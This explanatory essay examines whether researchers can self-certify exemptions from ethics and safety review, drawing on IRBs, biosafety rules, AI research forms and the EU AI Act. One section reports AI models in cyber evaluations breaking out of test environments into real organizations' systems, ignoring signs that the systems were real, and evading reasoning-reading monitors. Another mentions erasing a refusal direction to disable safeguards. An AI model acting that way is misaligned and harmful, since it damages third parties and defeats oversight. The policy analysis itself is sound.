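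Cornell University made a narrower decision about Facebook's emotional contagion study. Facebook had changed the news feeds of 310,000 randomly selected users to see whether people take on the emotions of those around them, according to the Indiana University McKinney School of Law. Jeffrey Hancock, a Cornell professor, was one of the paper's three authors. On June 30, 2014, about two weeks after publication, Cornell issued a statement, which *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. Its IRB had therefore concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" and that Cornell did not have to review the study.

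The IRB decided a question about one professor's role and did not find that the experiment was exempt, low in risk or ethically acceptable. The statement as reproduced there doesn't date the decision, but *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* reports that, by Cornell's account, Facebook ran the experiment before anyone consulted the IRB. The journal received the paper on October 23, 2013, according to The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014).

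The authors gave the journal a somewhat different reason. According to the journal's later expression of concern, quoted by Retraction Watch, they wrote that the project fell outside Cornell's program because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". Cornell also said in its statement that its researchers took part in "initial discussions", but it isn't clear whether these came before the experiment. If they did, an IRB could have raised the users' consent while the plan could still change.

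VentureBeat's *Cornell University* reports that Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, agreed with Cornell that OHRP's policy did not require the university's IRB to review the Facebook study. Meyer also led a group of ethicists who defended the study in *Nature* and warned that the fierce criticism "perpetuates the presumption that research is dangerous". How much the study harmed users is therefore disputed. But many critics objected to treating acceptance of Facebook's terms of use as consent, and Cornell's IRB never considered that question.

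A comparison like Hall and colleagues' would count neither case as a mistake if the charts led to the same answers. Making the determination more carefully would have helped only if the institution had asked about something other than whether the rule applied.

### What a fair test would measure

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that neither OHRP nor the Food and Drug Administration had assessed how well IRB reviews protect people, partly because there are no validated measures. Rosenfeld explains that a direct test is difficult because it would need a comparison group of people who took part in unreviewed research. Testing who classifies projects more accurately is easier, because an expert can judge a classification without waiting to see whether anyone is harmed.

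A university could take a random sample of new projects, including some that plainly need the full board, and collect two decisions on whether each is exempt. The researcher would fill out the form, and the review office would decide without seeing the result. A panel of outside experts would then judge every project without knowing either decision. The panel would need the actual questionnaires and recruitment messages, because if the form left out a fact, everyone could make the same mistake. At least two members should judge each project separately before discussing it. If they often disagree, some of the apparent mistakes are due to ambiguous rules.

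The researchers' answers must also have consequences, unlike in the wizard pilot. An "exempt" result would let the researcher start at once, at least for some randomly chosen projects, and the panel could stop any study it found dangerous.

The university should report wrong exemptions, needless referrals and days of delay separately for the office and the researchers. It would need far more than 60 projects to compare the two. Suppose the office wrongly exempted 5 percent of all projects and researchers wrongly exempted 10 percent. If each decided on a separate group of projects, the university would need about 430 projects per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Having both decide on the same projects should reduce that number, because they would probably make mistakes on many of the same ones.

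The panel should also record which projects deserved review even though the rules didn't require it. Otherwise, if the researcher and the office both decided that another study like Minnesota's didn't require review, the test would count both decisions as correct.

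## Whether simple questions can pick out low-risk machine learning work

A university would first need a suitable form before it could run such a test on AI research. OHRP's checklist works for a survey because the researcher knows the participants' ages and whether anyone will record their names. Machine learning has no settled list of comparable facts. Biologists have had one for decades, and some people trying to sort AI research by risk have borrowed from it.

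### The exempt classes in genetic engineering

The NIH Guidelines are safety rules for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and related molecules. Institutions that receive NIH money for such work must follow them. Each institution has a biosafety committee, which does roughly what an IRB does for research on people. The Guidelines divide experiments into six classes. For example, making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it requires approval from both the committee and NIH's director, while buying genetically altered mice is exempt.

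The exempt classes mostly depend on facts about the material. Middle Tennessee State University's *Experiments that are Exempt under NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists a synthetic molecule as exempt if it cannot replicate in a living cell, is not designed to integrate into DNA, and does not produce a toxin with a median lethal dose in vertebrates of less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. A biologist can often look up the lethal dose. These questions are easy to answer because other scientists have already measured the toxins and sorted microbes by name into four risk groups.

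Even with clear categories, some universities don't leave the decision entirely to the researcher. Under Tulane University's *Review Procedure*, the lead researcher makes the initial decision about whether the work is exempt, and the full committee reviews every application it receives. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure of their category to register the work. North Dakota State University's *NIH Guidelines Resource* requires researchers to submit even exempt studies for review.

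NIH now wants to replace the Guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, covers a broader range of biological hazards and has three tiers of review but no list of exempt experiments. Work with unmodified microbes from the safest risk group falls outside the policy. Everything in the lowest tier still needs approval before it starts, although one committee member can give it. The current rules do not permit such delegated review (NIH, 2026), so the change would help researchers who now wait for a full committee. Others would wait longer. For example, researchers can now begin creating genetically altered mice at the lowest containment level as soon as they notify the committee, but under the draft they would need approval first. NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for fall 2026.

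### Jordan's committee for AI research

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, modeled an AI review committee mainly on the biosafety committee. Jordan argued that vague standards of risk lead IRBs to make very different demands of similar studies, and that AI researchers could avoid this with risk groups and containment levels like those in biology. In this proposal, local committees would handle most projects and send the most worrying ones to a federal committee.

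| Level of review | Examples from Jordan's proposal |
|---|---|
| Exempt | Teaching demonstrations on systems without a network connection; buying commercial AI to study it or teach with it |
| Notice to the local committee | Reverse engineering an existing system when the outcome is uncertain |
| Local approval | Testing an algorithm meant to adapt to signs of stress, without people or animals |
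| Local approval and federal advice before anyone takes part | Pilot studies of self-correcting algorithms with healthy volunteers |
| Local and federal review, with advice on containment | Deploying a self-correcting system in a loosely controlled network |
| Local and federal review | Deploying a system without a reliable way to shut it down |

The exempt examples depend on facts that a researcher knows, such as whether the system is on a network, but these facts are a poor guide to danger. For example, someone could buy access to a powerful commercial model and search for prompts that make it explain nerve agents. This work would seem to be exempt because it studies the characteristics of a commercial product.

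The four risk groups are harder to apply. A project belongs in the lowest group if it poses "no threats to human or animal decision-making capacity or welfare". Jordan puts autocorrect in the next group up because it may weaken people's ability to write correctly. A biologist can look up a virus's risk group, but an AI researcher using Jordan's groups has to predict how a technology will affect human abilities.

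One of the categories is also out of date. A self-correcting system in an open network presumably seemed exotic in 2019, but coding agents now routinely browse the web and fix their own errors. So under Jordan's scheme, a student's agent project could go to a federal committee.

### Training compute and the starting model

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can be measured very precisely. A researcher can estimate it beforehand by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data and then by six, and can later check the estimate against the computing cluster's logs. The EU's AI Act uses this measure for companies, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

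This question would identify the largest training runs but almost nothing at a university. Suppose a student fine-tunes an open model with 7 billion parameters on about a thousand virology papers, or 10 million tokens. That takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the EU's figure is about 24 million times higher. Another student tests a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) on a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens of ordinary text, which takes about three times as many operations as the virology project. A ranking by compute would therefore rate the optimizer test as riskier. But the virology model gets nearly all its abilities from the original training by the company that released it, and a question about new training doesn't cover that.

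A compute threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. The university would have to keep lowering its threshold to identify equally capable models, and each lower threshold would also cover more harmless work.

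Asking which model a project starts from deals with the inheritance directly. The university could keep a list of highly capable models, much as biologists keep lists of pathogens, and researchers would check their model against it. The model's name and version appear in the project's code, so an auditor can check the answer in minutes. Keeping the list current would be much harder, because someone would have to test new models soon after release. Under the draft biosafety policy, a microbe's absence from the higher-risk lists does not automatically put it in the safest group. A university could likewise require review for any large unlisted model until someone has tested it.

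Even an up-to-date list of models would not account for what researchers add to them. A modest model may become more capable after fine-tuning, or when a program lets it search, run code and try again. And a project that uses a listed model may be harmless if it only measures how fast the model runs.

### Hazardous subject matter

A broad question about whether a project involves biology, chemistry or offensive cyber work is easy to answer, but a student who trains a program to recognize skin cancer would have to say yes. Narrower wording tends to require judgment. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes levels of access to the evidence behind safety papers. A single expert could sometimes review confidential evidence, but a full panel would be needed for material involving deception, offensive cyber work, systemic risk thresholds or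 "CBRN-uplift" (how much the material would help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm). A researcher knows whether a dataset mentions anthrax, but has to estimate uplift. Because some authors will choose too low a level, the proposal would let reviewers change it.

Questions about data types are more promising. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort newly created biological data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from it. Nearly all data would be at level 0, which has no restrictions. Level 4 includes laboratory results showing which changes make a potentially pandemic virus spread more easily or cause worse disease than known natural strains.

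There is some evidence that data type predicts what a model can do. Developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and the models performed worse on virus-related tasks. When some of the people behind the five-level proposal fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But a model may learn more than expected from lower-level data, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would then have to revise the scheme.

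Bloomfield and colleagues also criticize existing policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen, which leaves too much to local opinion. Yet they use the same phrase to define their own levels 1 to 4. They regard these definitions as a first draft and want an expert board to replace them with named viral families, data types and quantities. Researchers would then classify their own data with a simple tool before collecting it, and a committee would review the result by a guaranteed deadline. They think it is probably inappropriate to leave the whole process to researchers and their institutions.

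The virology student's project could get past all these checks. It trains only on published papers, which any library has and which are neither new data nor one of the listed types. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bars federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but does not prohibit purely computational work unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved.

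### Agents, people and release

An agent is a model that takes actions through software, such as sending messages or running programs. Whether it can reach anything outside a closed test environment seems a simple question, and a network administrator can check the settings. Requiring review when the answer is yes would cover agents that browse live websites, but not a chatbot that gives a person dangerous instructions, because the person would carry them out. Researchers can also mistakenly believe an environment is closed, for instance if they forget that their software downloads updates.

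*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests requiring a person's explicit, logged authorization for any physical experiment that an AI initiates, any irreversible intervention, and any release of a self-modifying agent. Researchers should easily recognize a physical experiment, but "irreversible" is less clear, since even sending an e-mail can't be undone.

Researchers have decades of practice with questions about human participants, but AI researchers still reach their answers in different ways. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) and *ReasoningShield* (2025) both marked the NeurIPS checklist's question about IRB approval "not applicable". The first did so because the "user" in every trial was another AI model, which anyone can confirm from the code. The second had human experts label texts for safety, and its authors judged that this did not make the experts research subjects.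 They may well be right, for the same reason that the student's volunteers may not be subjects when they only rate a model's answers. But if a form asked whether anyone outside the team would do anything for the project, the researchers would answer yes because of the labelers, and someone else would decide the legal question.

University guidance on AI protocols also mixes facts and judgments. Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, gives an Emory University reviewer's own view that review by an AI expert is usually appropriate if participants talk to a generative model without a fixed script, or if AI influences their diagnosis or treatment. A fixed model that outlines tumors in old brain scans would usually not need expert review. A researcher could sort most of these cases without help. It is harder to say whether a model trained on identifiable records "may disclose"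 something about a patient when the team distributes the model.

For clinical studies, the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives reviewers seven questions, the sixth of which is about exemption. Before reaching it, reviewers may have had to request details of how the developers validated the system, and the study may already have gone to the full board because its AI poses more than minimal risk. That order works for a reviewer who has a full protocol, but not for a form meant to be quick.

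Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023), in *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, tried adding questions about AI to IRB applications at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and considered the questions relevant to exempt research too. They reported that reviews were faster and reviewers more confident, but this doesn't show that reviewers classified more projects correctly.

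All these questions are about protecting participants and the people in the data. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that AI can also harm communities. For example, a study of de-identified data, which no IRB would have to review, could produce a model that works badly for one ethnic group. They suggest that investigators assess the risks to society in advance, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review requires. That is good advice, but investigators can't make that assessment by answering a yes-or-no question.

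Finally, the university could ask whether the team will release model weights, the numbers that let others run and alter the model. Release matters because nobody can recall the copies, and it is easy to verify afterward because the files are public. At the start, though, a researcher can only report a plan, and anyone who hasn't thought about release can truthfully answer "no plans to release." A question about releasing methods would flag nearly every project, because nearly every research paper describes a method.

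### Facts and forecasts

A university could instead drop these markers and ask researchers to certify that they see "no foreseeable misuse", but an auditor could not show that their answers were false. Optimistic researchers would nearly always say yes, while scrupulous ones might never do so, since a better optimizer also helps people who train models for bad purposes.

The July federal policy requires researchers to make a judgment of this sort. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether a life sciences proposal meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research and attest to the answer in writing. The definition includes whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and researchers must consider biological, technological, informational and epistemic risks. The institution must also attest that the researcher's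 answer is correct.

Structured scoring can make judgments about risk more orderly. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, sort research on deceptive AI into four levels modeled on biosafety levels. An evaluator scores what the deceptive mechanism could do if misused, regardless of the researcher's intentions. The five scores are for the number of ethical principles at stake, how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. The highest score sets the level. A program that bluffs at poker gets level 1, while one designed to evade detection gets level 4.

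Ignoring intentions is sensible, because a researcher's good purpose doesn't stop someone else from copying the mechanism. But the scores are still forecasts. When two of the framework's designers classified borderline cases, each independently relied on a criterion that was not in the written rules, which one called "transferability" and the other "probability of real-world harm". They take this convergence as a sign that the concept is useful, but it also suggests that a graduate student following only the written rules might score those cases differently.

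### An eight-question form

The following form is an invented example for a university that reviews hazards from models as well as risks to participants. A researcher who answers "no" to all eight questions files the form and starts work. If any answer is "yes", a person must review the project.

1. Will any training run use more than 10²³ operations?
2. Will the project use a model on the university's list of highly capable models?
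3. Will the team train on datasets of pathogen sequences, laboratory measurements of pathogens, recipes for toxic chemicals, or working attack code?
4. Will any program be able to send anything outside a closed test environment?
5. Will people outside the team take part, or will the team use identifiable personal data, without a completed IRB determination?
6. Does the team plan to publish model weights?
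7. Does the team plan to publish a way to remove a model's safeguards?
8. Does the team foresee any misuse of the results?

Suppose five projects come in. The optimizer student is training a small model on ordinary text. An interpretability team wants to record a listed open model's internal activity to understand how it works, without changing the model. A third researcher has completed the IRB's exemption form for an anonymous survey of adults who use chatbots. The virology student is using an unlisted model to help classmates with laboratory methods and hasn't thought about release. The last team is building an agent that uses a listed model to book travel on live websites.

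| Question | Optimizer | Interpretability | Survey | Virology papers | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Listed model | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Hazardous data | No | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Outside access | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. People or personal data | No | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Safeguards | No | No | No | No | No |
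| 8. Misuse | No | No | No | No | No |
| Result | Exempt | Review | Exempt | Exempt | Review |

The optimizer and the survey are rightly exempt, and someone should look at an agent that can spend money on live websites. Referring the interpretability study is unnecessary because anyone can already download the model and the team is only observing it.

The virology project is wrongly exempted. Some of the papers explain how laboratories grow and alter dangerous viruses, and the student is building a model to answer questions about those methods. A reviewer might approve the project after removing a few papers or getting a promise to keep the weights private. The student answered every question honestly, since papers are not "datasets" in the ordinary sense, the student had no plan to publish weights, and helping classmates doesn't feel like misuse.

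The university could correct both errors by rewriting four questions:

- Question 2 becomes: "Will the team change the weights of a listed model or connect it to new tools?"
- Question 3 becomes: "Will the team train on any material, including published papers, mainly about a pathogen, toxic chemical or attack technique on the attached list?"
- Question 6 becomes: "Might anyone outside the team receive the weights of a model that the team has fine-tuned? If undecided, answer yes."
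- Question 8 becomes: "Will the team deliberately train or instruct a model to deceive people, evade monitoring or ignore its safeguards?"

The interpretability study is now exempt, the virology project goes to review on questions 3 and 6, and the web agent still goes to review. But the new wording also requires review for low-risk work, such as a student's program that sorts virology abstracts by year, or the bluffing poker program. The form was rewritten to fit five projects, so it naturally gets those five right. The university would need to test it on projects that its designers had not seen.

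### When a project changes

Suppose the interpretability team certifies its study under the revised form and then finds the part of the model's internal activity that controls refusals. This is realistic, because in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the internal activity largely determined whether the model refused harmful requests. Erasing that direction removed most refusals with little effect on the model's other abilities. A team that began by observing a model could end up with an easy way to disable its safeguards, even though every answer on its form had been true.

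Fine-tuning can also have unexpected effects. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that some then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Starace and colleagues put that study at level 3 of 4 solely because of the number of ethical principles at stake, as none of the other scores was above 2.

Both biological policies account for changes in the research. Under the draft biosafety policy, researchers must get approval before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment, and approval lasts at most three years. The July policy requires researchers to keep evaluating their work. If federally funded research may have come to meet the policy's definition of dangerous, the lead researcher must stop at once and notify the funder and the institution within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognize and report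 the change can lose eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Both duties depend on the researcher realizing that something important has changed. For machine learning, a university could make this easier by naming the events that require a new form. A team would have to file again before it:

- switches to another starting model or adds a new source of training data;
- gives a program a new tool, account or network connection;
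- brings in participants or personal data;
- shares weights with anyone outside the team.

Researchers could apply these triggers because each is something they decide to do. Ordinary experimentation also wouldn't set them off. Someone testing an optimizer may run 200 versions with different settings in a week, so a rule like Ohio State's, which requires a new form for every revision to an exempt study, would be unworkable.

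Hazardous results are different because nobody chooses them. A trigger such as "the model has become dangerous" would require researchers to make the forecast that the form was meant to avoid. A fixed test would be more practical. The team could give the model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, then stop work and file the form again if the refusal rate fell by ten percentage points or more.

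The test would need enough requests to make a large drop by chance unlikely. Suppose the model refuses 90 percent of such requests and fine-tuning doesn't change that rate. If each answer is independent, a team using 50 requests would see a drop of at least ten points by chance about 7 percent of the time. With 200 requests, that would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. A test of that size would cause few needless referrals, and a student could run it in an afternoon. But it would measure only refusals. The virology model might refuse as often as before while giving better answers to the questions it does accept, and a model that never had safeguards would show no drop. The interpretability team wouldn't run the test, because the team does no fine-tuning.

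The team could also complete the form again before publishing. By then it would know whether it had found a way to remove safeguards and whether it meant to share the weights, which it could only predict at the start. It would be too late to change the experiment, but the team could still withhold the weights or leave out the working details of the method.

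## What happens when hazardous work is declared exempt

If a student wrongly declares a study exempt in which twenty volunteers rate a model's answers, any harm will probably be limited to the volunteers. The harm could reach people with no connection to the university if a student makes the same mistake about fine-tuning a model on virology papers and then shares the weights. This is a reason to take the decision away from AI researchers, even at a university that lets them decide whether their surveys are exempt. The strength of this reason depends on how often hazardous work is wrongly declared exempt and whether a second person would notice.

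### When a confirmation is worth its cost

Let *p* be the share of declared-exempt projects that are hazardous, *d* the share of those that a reviewer would catch, *L* the average loss when a hazardous project goes ahead, and *c* the cost of one confirmation. Having the institution confirm every exemption pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.1 percent of AI projects declared exempt are hazardous, that reviewers would catch half of them, and that confirming each exemption costs $500. The university then checks 2,000 projects, at a cost of $1 million, for each hazardous one it stops. Confirmation is worth its cost only if the hazardous projects it stops would have caused an average loss of more than $1 million.

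The same university might do better to let researchers certify their own surveys as exempt. Suppose 2 percent of the surveys that researchers declare exempt needed review, and each of these does $10,000 of harm on average. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents $100 of harm per survey but costs $500. If only 0.1 percent of AI projects declared exempt are hazardous, but each of these does $10 million of harm on average, a reviewer who catches half of them prevents $5,000 of harm per project checked.

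Most hazardous projects would never hurt anyone. Suppose one in 1,000 of them leads to a disaster that costs $5 billion. The average loss per hazardous project is then $5 million, and confirmation is well worth its cost. But a university with 1,000 declared-exempt projects a year would stop one hazardous project every two years and prevent one disaster every 2,000 years. Its administrators would spend half a million dollars a year on confirmation and see no benefit. They could not learn from experience whether the policy worked, and they would be tempted to drop it.

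*L* should also include only the harm that stopping the project would prevent. If another laboratory is about to publish the same method, stopping the student would prevent little harm.

The answer is just as sensitive to the other figures. A low catch rate is realistic, because a hazardous project that its own researcher honestly considers exempt will often look harmless in its written description. Delay can also cause harm, because some of the delayed projects make AI safer. Suppose one declared-exempt project in 200 tests a safeguard, and a three-week wait for confirmation allows $100,000 of harm that the safeguard would have prevented. Averaged over all 200 projects, that harm adds $500 to the cost of each confirmation.

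| Assumptions | Share caught | Cost of one confirmation | Loss above which confirmation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50% | $500 | $1 million |
| Reviewers catch little | 5% | $500 | $10 million |
| Delay to safety work counted | 50% | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Both changes | 5% | $1,000 | $20 million |

Nobody has measured these quantities for machine learning, and reasonable people could disagree about the average loss by a factor of a thousand. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that anyone who wants every exemption confirmed has to believe both that the catch rate is decent and that the loss is large.

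The university can also confirm only some exemptions. Suppose 10,000 declared-exempt projects include 10 hazardous ones, and one extra question identifies a group of 1,000 projects that includes 8 of the 10. At the original catch rate and cost, confirming those 1,000 pays if the average loss is above $125,000, while confirming the other 9,000 pays only if it is above $4.5 million. For any loss between those figures, the institution should decide for the smaller group and leave the rest to researchers, so high stakes are a better argument for moving part of the decision to the institution than for moving all of it.

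### Ignorance, mistaken facts and deceit

How often reviewers catch a wrong declaration depends on why it is wrong. The virology student knew what was in the training data but did not realize that published papers belonged in the hazardous category. A reviewer who knows the categories can usually catch this kind of mistake by reading a description of the project. A clearer question, with definitions and someone to ask, can prevent it with less effort.

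A researcher may instead understand the question but have a fact wrong, for example by believing that a seventeen-year-old volunteer is an adult. A reviewer who reads the form sees the same false statement and has no reason to doubt it. The remedy is to check the fact itself, in this case by confirming the volunteer's date of birth.

Prior confirmation also offers little protection against deceit, as COGR pointed out. The remedy is to require a specific written answer that someone may later check, and to penalize false answers.

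The 50 percent catch rate could arise as follows. Suppose researchers declare ten hazardous projects exempt, six out of ignorance, three because they have the facts wrong and one to deceive. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the first group, none of the second and 20 percent of the third will stop five on average. If the university then rewrites its form, better questions will leave the reviewer less to catch. Suppose they reduce the errors from ignorance from six to one. Five hazardous projects remain, and the reviewer stops only one of them on average. The hazardous share has halved to 0.05 percent and the catch rate has dropped to 20 percent, so confirmation now pays only if the average loss exceeds $5 million.

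Even the 80 percent may be generous, since review boards misapply the categories too.

### Test environments that were not closed

A series of incidents in 2026 shows how everyone involved can miss a factual error. Anthropic regularly tests its Claude models' ability to carry out cyberattacks so that it can design safeguards before releasing them. In these exercises, a model has to find hidden information on a machine in a fictional setting. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. One outside partner had built all the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

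Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies involved, neither of which knew they were happening. The earliest of the four incidents dated from January, but Anthropic found none of them until late July. The two affected organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

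Suppose Anthropic had used a form that asked, "Is the environment closed?" The researcher would have answered "yes" in good faith, but the answer would have been wrong. A reviewer who wanted evidence could have read the instructions to the model, found the statement that there was no internet access, and confirmed the exemption. The revised eight-question form might have sent the tests to a human reviewer anyway, because the tests connected a highly capable model to new tools. But that reviewer would have caught the mistake only by asking someone to test whether the model could reach the internet.

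A better question would be "Who tried to reach the internet from inside the environment, on what date, and what happened?" A researcher who has to write "nobody" will probably arrange a test. The form should also name the person responsible for the network, since two organizations can each assume that the other has checked. Anthropic lists careful validation of every route to the internet before testing begins as one measure that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

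A connection test done before a run can miss a breakout that happens during it. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before that run, "closed" would have been a fair answer, and an ordinary connection test would probably have supported it. Only monitoring during the run could have revealed the breakout. In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An honest answer in that case would have sent the project to review.

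Automated monitors can make the same mistake as a reviewer who trusts the form. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old incidents, those that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the most worrying case because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behavior.

The harm from wrongly declaring work exempt also depends on the model. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as mainly operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also pursued their tasks recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed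 how serious the problem was, so a researcher filling in a form could hardly have predicted it.

The tests were themselves safety work, and Anthropic interrupted that work when it stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began the search. A review that routinely delayed the tests would also have held up safety work. Testing a connection takes far less time than a committee review, and in this case it would have been more likely to find the error.

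### Dangerous biology

US policy on dual-use biological research, which could serve harmful as well as useful purposes, starts with the investigator's own judgment. Under a policy issued in 2024 and due to take effect on May 6, 2025, investigators would have first identified covered work, and their institution would then have confirmed their assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that an executive order of May 5 required the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. The replacement, the July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research, came more than 14 months after the order.

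The new U.S. government policy still has the investigator decide and the institution confirm the answer, but it adds federal checks. The funding agency reviews the investigator's attestation for every proposal it is considering and looks for dangerous work that the investigator and institution missed. If the work is potentially dangerous, a single independent federal body must review it before the agency can fund it. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which investigators said "no".

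If the investigator, the institution and the agency each independently missed half of the dangerous proposals, one in eight would get through. But they all read much the same proposal, so a fact that misleads one will tend to mislead the others. Extra readers should help more when the mistake comes from not knowing what the category covers. The new policy may make such mistakes more common because it replaces a list-based approach with a definition based on risk. Under that definition, work has dangerous potential if relevant experts would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood".

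Investigators who report potentially dangerous work have to prepare a risk-benefit analysis with their institution, then a fuller assessment and a safety plan if the agency is interested, and then wait for a review that should take up to 90 days. This gives them a reason to answer "no" in doubtful cases. But a deliberately false "no" can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal life sciences funding, which encourages them to answer "maybe" instead.

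Nobody yet knows how often investigators will wrongly declare hazardous work exempt. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies. The 2025 order's suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are running.

Evidence about earlier policies is limited and disputed. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports critics' complaint that NIH kept funding risky experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during a pause that began in 2014. A 2017 policy created a federal review panel, but the panel never examined those experiments and reviewed only a handful of others. Health officials denied that the Wuhan work met the official definition. The 2017 policy relied on the funding agency to refer proposals to the panel, so if leaving out the Wuhan work was an error, the researchers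 were not solely responsible. The small number of referrals could mean that dangerous proposals were rare or that the agency missed many of them. No count exists of the proposals it should have referred, so the question remains unsettled.

### AI systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk

The EU's AI Act also provides for an exemption decision, though for products rather than research. The Act treats AI systems used for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk and imposes extra duties. Under article 6(3), a provider may decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. A system that only does preparatory work for a human decision might qualify, but one that profiles individuals never does.

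The provider does not need anyone's agreement, but it must write down its assessment before selling the system or putting it into use, give the assessment to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised against this, arguing that it would undermine accountability and public trust. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then restored the requirement. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), became law in July 2026. It calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but reduces the information that providers have to enter.

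Keeping the register was probably the right choice, because an authority can ask for a provider's assessment only if it knows the system exists. Without the register, it might learn of a wrongly classified system only when someone complained. A short entry is enough to inform the authority, but outsiders will find it harder to challenge a classification if the entry gives little explanation.

No error rate exists here either. The duties for systems on the list do not apply until December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Providers will probably err toward deciding that their systems are not high-risk, because a provider that calls its system high-risk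 takes on all the extra duties, while one that decides otherwise has to keep a document and fill in a short entry.

### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

American food companies have been declaring their own exemptions for much longer. Since 1958, a company has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using a food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognize the intended use as safe, an exception known as GRAS. The evidence for a GRAS use must be as good as for an additive, and the data that establish safety must be public, but the company can decide for itself that a substance meets this standard. GAO's *Food Safety* (2010) found that companies could do so without the FDA's approval or even its knowledge, and that the government had later banned a few substances once considered safe. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of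 potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) concludes that the FDA had since dealt with only a few of GAO's criticisms.

Some companies do notify the FDA voluntarily, and their notices provide the closest thing to an error rate in any of these fields. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis, covers 1,215 notices that the agency finished handling between 1998 and March 2025. The FDA had no questions about 961 of them, or 79 percent, and found that 23, about 2 percent, did not give a sufficient basis for the company's conclusion. In the other 231 cases, the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. Companies may withdraw for business reasons or because they expect an unfavorable response, so the share of unsupported conclusions lies between 2 and 21 percent. The ingredient may still be safe when a conclusion is unsupported, since the evidence may just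 be incomplete.

*A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm and Hansen, 2026), an analysis for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, cites the FDA's own account that substances regularly reach the food market after companies withdraw their notices.

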